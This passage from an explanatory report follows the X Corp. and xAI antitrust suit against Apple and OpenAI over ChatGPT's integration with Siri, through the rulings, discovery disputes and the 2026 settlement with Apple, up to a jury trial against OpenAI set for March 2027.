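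The plaintiffs can fairly object that this kind of sum measures present habits. iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* (2025) described their concern as the "billions of user prompts" that competitors need. If Siri becomes the normal way to reach a chatbot, the figure in the bottom row of the table will grow quickly, and a court that waits for that may act too late. But the case then rests on a forecast, and Apple's plan to add other chatbots matters even more.

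### Apps, browsers and proof of injury

Apple's other main defence was that iPhone users could reach competing chatbots through apps and browsers, and that X and Grok ranked high in the App Store's charts. The plaintiffs' claim that iPhone users who want a chatbot "have no choice but to use ChatGPT" is false if taken literally. Their narrower claim, that apps lack the "functionality, usability, and integration" ChatGPT has with Siri, is more plausible, because an app can't answer when someone asks Siri a question.

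BGR's *Judge Rules xAI's Lawsuit Against Apple Can Continue* called xAI's argument "somewhat flimsy" because nothing stops people from downloading another chatbot. The Google ruling shows why this technology journalist's objection isn't legally decisive. Google's users could switch search engines too, but Judge Mehta still found that defaults mattered because most people leave them alone. ChatGPT's position on the iPhone was much weaker than a default, though, because users had to opt in.

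OpenAI focused on injury. *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims* (Kalia, 2025) quotes OpenAI's lawyers, who wrote that xAI had not alleged "any non-speculative harm" from an option "for certain features on certain iPhones". They also accused Musk of "a campaign of lawfare". His motives don't decide the case, but injury is a serious obstacle, because an antitrust plaintiff has to show that weakened competition harmed it, not just that customers preferred another product. xAI at least competes directly with ChatGPT, but X Corp. runs a social network, and its injury depends heavily on the prediction that X would have become a super app capable of threatening the iPhone.

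### The judge lets the case continue

On 13 November 2025 Judge Mark Pittman denied both motions to dismiss. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly describe a violation of the law. Apple's statement that its deal was not exclusive was therefore of limited help, because the plaintiffs alleged the opposite and the judge had not yet weighed any evidence.

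Pittman did not explain his decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). He wrote only that the issues were "more well-suited" to summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when there is no real dispute about the important facts. He added that nobody should read the order as a judgment on the merits. Varona (2025), in *Apple, OpenAI Can't Yet Nix XAI Antitrust Suit, Judge Says*, thought he was suggesting that the parties might resolve the case without a jury.

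Pittman let the case proceed to discovery without endorsing the plaintiffs' theory. He did not decide whether chatbots form a separate market, whether the deal was exclusive in practice or how much competition it closed off, and he did not say whether he found the super-app argument convincing. In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other, including the contract that is central to the argument about exclusivity.

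## 2026: settlement with Apple and the case against OpenAI

### Apple turns to Google

While the lawyers were gathering evidence, Apple brought a second AI company into Siri. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The new models would help power a more personal Siri later that year. Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute, according to the companies' joint statement, which did not include a price.

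Siri uses Google's Gemini models but presents the answers as its own, whereas ChatGPT appears under its own name. The Google deal therefore doesn't directly contradict X Corp. and xAI's complaint that ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone. But it does suggest that OpenAI's contract left Apple free to put a major competitor's models at the centre of Siri. The contract could still have barred Apple from offering other chatbots under their own names, though there is no public evidence of such a clause.

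The deal also came late. Apple shipped the ChatGPT extension in December 2024 and had added no other chatbot by the time the plaintiffs sued in August 2025. The plaintiffs can argue that Apple looked for other partners only because it had been sued, but this is not very persuasive, since Apple had said on the day it announced the extension that it wanted other partners.

The Google deal damages the plaintiffs' case more for the future. The better Siri gets at answering questions itself, the fewer it needs to pass to OpenAI. In the rough foreclosure calculation above, the extension handled about 4% to 20% of chatbot requests. If the new Siri answered half of those without ChatGPT, the range would fall to 2% to 10%. Grok might be no better off, but the cause would then be Apple's own assistant rather than Apple's agreement with OpenAI.

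The ChatGPT extension is still available in iOS 27, through a menu where users of the new Siri choose between Siri and ChatGPT. If Apple adds Grok or another competitor to that menu, the plaintiffs will have little left to ask a court to stop, though they could still seek damages for the earlier period. Apple's stated intention to work with other chatbots helps rebut the claim of an exclusive contract, but it doesn't give competitors any users.

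Musk also objected to the Google deal, writing on X that it seemed an unreasonable concentration of power, given that Google also had Android and Chrome. This is awkward for his case, because his companies describe OpenAI as the monopolist in chatbots.

### Apple sues OpenAI

In July 2026, Apple filed a separate lawsuit in California against OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees. Apple alleged a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. In October, OpenAI accused a former employee of giving Apple files about an unreleased AI product, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't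 face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reports that the trial is set for that month.

These are allegations, and a quarrel in 2026 is weak evidence of what the two companies agreed in 2024. But the dispute does weaken the complaint's portrayal of two monopolists protecting each other. OpenAI wants to sell its own devices, which might compete with the iPhone.

### Fights over evidence

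The antitrust case moved quickly at first. In October 2025 X Corp. and xAI opposed moving it out of Fort Worth, partly because the court there was fast. Judge Pittman kept the case there and remarked that the companies ought to move their headquarters to Fort Worth if they liked litigating there so much, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. The same day he put the case on a four-week trial docket beginning 19 October 2026, as MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025) reported.

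By late January 2026 the court file had more than 135 entries, and the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas described it as "replete with countless discovery disputes". In the hearing about OpenAI's source code, the plaintiffs also asked for a search of Jan Leike's records. Leike, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI in May 2024, a month before Apple announced the extension. The magistrate judge asked OpenAI for further argument before deciding.

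The most serious accusation came on 2 February, when OpenAI (2026) told the court that xAI was systematically destroying evidence by using Signal and XChat, messaging services that can delete messages automatically. Its main evidence was a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He called disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company". He said he discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat, and that Musk set the messages to disappear within a week. Some of the messages were about Grok's performance against competitors, which is directly relevant to whether the Apple deal harmed xAI.

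OpenAI had asked the plaintiffs to admit that staff used auto-deleting messaging tools for matters relevant to the suit. The plaintiffs first refused to answer, then denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI objected that this proved nothing, since the tools would have deleted the messages. It also said the only internal documents it had received were a handful of corporate policies.

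The declaration is specific, but the former executive who made it now works for OpenAI. It is more believable because a Delaware court found in 2022 that people around Musk had likely let relevant Signal messages disappear during his fight with Twitter. Intent is harder to establish. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them, and many people use disappearing messages simply to keep business private. But the former executive said that Musk chose short settings so that messages would not survive. The executive also said he could not recall any instruction to preserve documents for Musk's other lawsuit against OpenAI.

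OpenAI also used Musk's 2024 threat against him. A company has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and OpenAI argued that Musk probably expected one on 10 June 2024, when he threatened to ban Apple devices. The posts are weak evidence for that date, because he complained about security and threatened a ban, not a lawsuit. The argument is much easier to make for early August 2025, when Musk was publicly promising legal action.

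Law360 reported that in April X Corp. accused OpenAI of having "persistently evaded" its requests for documents. Apple meanwhile tried to stop the plaintiffs from questioning Tim Cook under oath. In May the judge refused to make Apple search Cook's files but allowed a search of its software chief's files. Those files were a reasonable place to look for why Apple chose ChatGPT and turned down Grok.

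Later that month, *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions* (Brewer, 2026) described the two companies' complaints that X Corp. would not schedule enough sworn interviews with its employees. X Corp. called the demand "simply opportunism at its most brazen", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Emails Take Center Stage in X’s Antitrust Suit* (2026). The court had also ordered the plaintiffs to hand over Musk's emails and other communications, and they were asking for a pause while they contested the order.

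### The settlement with Apple

The case against Apple ended on 14 September 2026, five weeks before the trial docket was due to open, but the claims against OpenAI remained. By then xAI had become SpaceXAI, and SpaceX owned both it and X Corp. SpaceXAI and X Corp. told the court that they had "resolved their claims" and asked it to dismiss them with prejudice, which bars the companies from bringing the same claims again. Apple did not oppose the request, and Pittman granted it that day (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*).

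The filing did not explain why the plaintiffs had given up these claims. It also did not say whether there was a settlement, as Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) noted. The argument that followed showed that there was one.

On 15 September OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the agreement. It said the terms might undermine the claims SpaceXAI was still pursuing against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had agreed to add Grok to Siri, for instance, OpenAI could argue that its own contract had never prevented this. If Apple had promised to help the plaintiffs at trial, OpenAI would want jurors to know this when they heard Apple's witnesses. Neither term is known to be in the agreement.

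OpenAI also had a financial interest in the settlement. Companies that take part in an antitrust conspiracy are each liable for all of the damage, and one that loses at trial can't make the others pay a share. Courts triple the damages, then subtract what other defendants have paid in settlements. If a jury found $1 billion in damages and Apple had paid $400 million to settle, the judge would triple the damages to $3 billion and subtract Apple's payment, so OpenAI would owe $2.6 billion. If Apple had paid nothing, OpenAI would owe the full $3 billion.

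Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported that the judge first ordered the companies to give him a copy of the settlement to read in private. The court then refused OpenAI's request to see it, finding the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Because the judge had asked to read the agreement first, it probably contains nothing that plainly contradicts the claims against OpenAI. This inference is modest because the rules of evidence already restrict using settlements to prove or disprove a disputed claim. The size of any payment would matter only after a verdict against OpenAI.

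*xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the dismissal was voluntary, so no judge or jury decided whether Apple had broken the law. Dismissal "with prejudice" stops Musk's companies from suing Apple again over the same claims, but it doesn't mean they lost in court. Apple may have paid a great deal, or the plaintiffs may have concluded that they would lose. Companies settle both strong and weak cases to avoid a trial, so the dismissal is poor evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

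### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

The plaintiffs can pursue OpenAI alone, but they still have to prove what Apple did, because a claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the agreement here is between OpenAI and Apple, which has left the case. They also have yet to prove that the agreement was exclusive, that it foreclosed competition, and that OpenAI has power in a separate chatbot market. The market share figure in the complaint dates from August 2025.

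Grok's exclusion is probably the hardest part of the case against OpenAI to prove. Apple controls what goes into its operating system, and it turned Grok down. If it did so because of quality, safety or a preference for dealing with one partner at a time, OpenAI is not responsible, even if the decision hurt xAI. The plaintiffs need evidence that OpenAI asked for the exclusion, paid for it or wrote it into the contract. OpenAI argued in 2025 that the complaint's materials contradicted the claim of exclusivity, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025).

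Apple's departure also makes it harder to get its employees to testify in person. A federal court generally can't force witnesses who don't work for a party to travel from California to a trial in Texas. Unless Apple's employees come voluntarily, the jury may have to rely on recorded testimony, which makes the spring disputes over who would answer questions more important than they seemed at the time.

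Apple's exit hurts X Corp. more than SpaceXAI, because X Corp.'s alleged injury depended largely on the super-app argument, which was about the iPhone. Both companies would also find it harder to get a useful court order, since an order against OpenAI would not by itself put Grok into Siri.

European regulators could avoid many of these problems. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for large platforms that the European Commission designates, so the Commission doesn't have to prove a secret exclusive agreement first. The law can cover virtual assistants, but by September 2026 the Commission had not designated one, Constantin reported. In March, European commercial broadcasters had asked it to designate assistants including Siri through a route that doesn't require a minimum number of users, which it had already used for the iPad's operating system. In its first review of the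 law, on 28 April, the Commission called the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI and declined to add a new category for AI. The Commission already has the power to deal with an assistant that favours one chatbot, but has not yet used that power.

### The trial in March 2027

The case against OpenAI will go before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, about five months later than first planned. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), relayed the date from a Reuters report in late November and gave no reason for the delay. Apple's exit so close to the original trial date and the arguments over evidence are plausible causes.

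OpenAI has hired Gary Bornstein of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore as its lead trial lawyer. He also leads the long-running antitrust case over the App Store that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought against Apple, OpenAI's former co-defendant. That case involved a dispute over how to define the market, which can matter a great deal in antitrust cases. In 2021 the judge rejected both sides' definitions and wrote her own. John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will lead for Musk's companies.

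Pittman may still decide some or all of the case before the trial by summary judgment, as he suggested in November 2025. 凤凰网 mentioned no such ruling in its report on the coming trial. The exclusivity claim is the most likely to be resolved this way, because a jury would have little to decide if the contract leaves Apple free to add other chatbots and the plaintiffs have no evidence of pressure from OpenAI.
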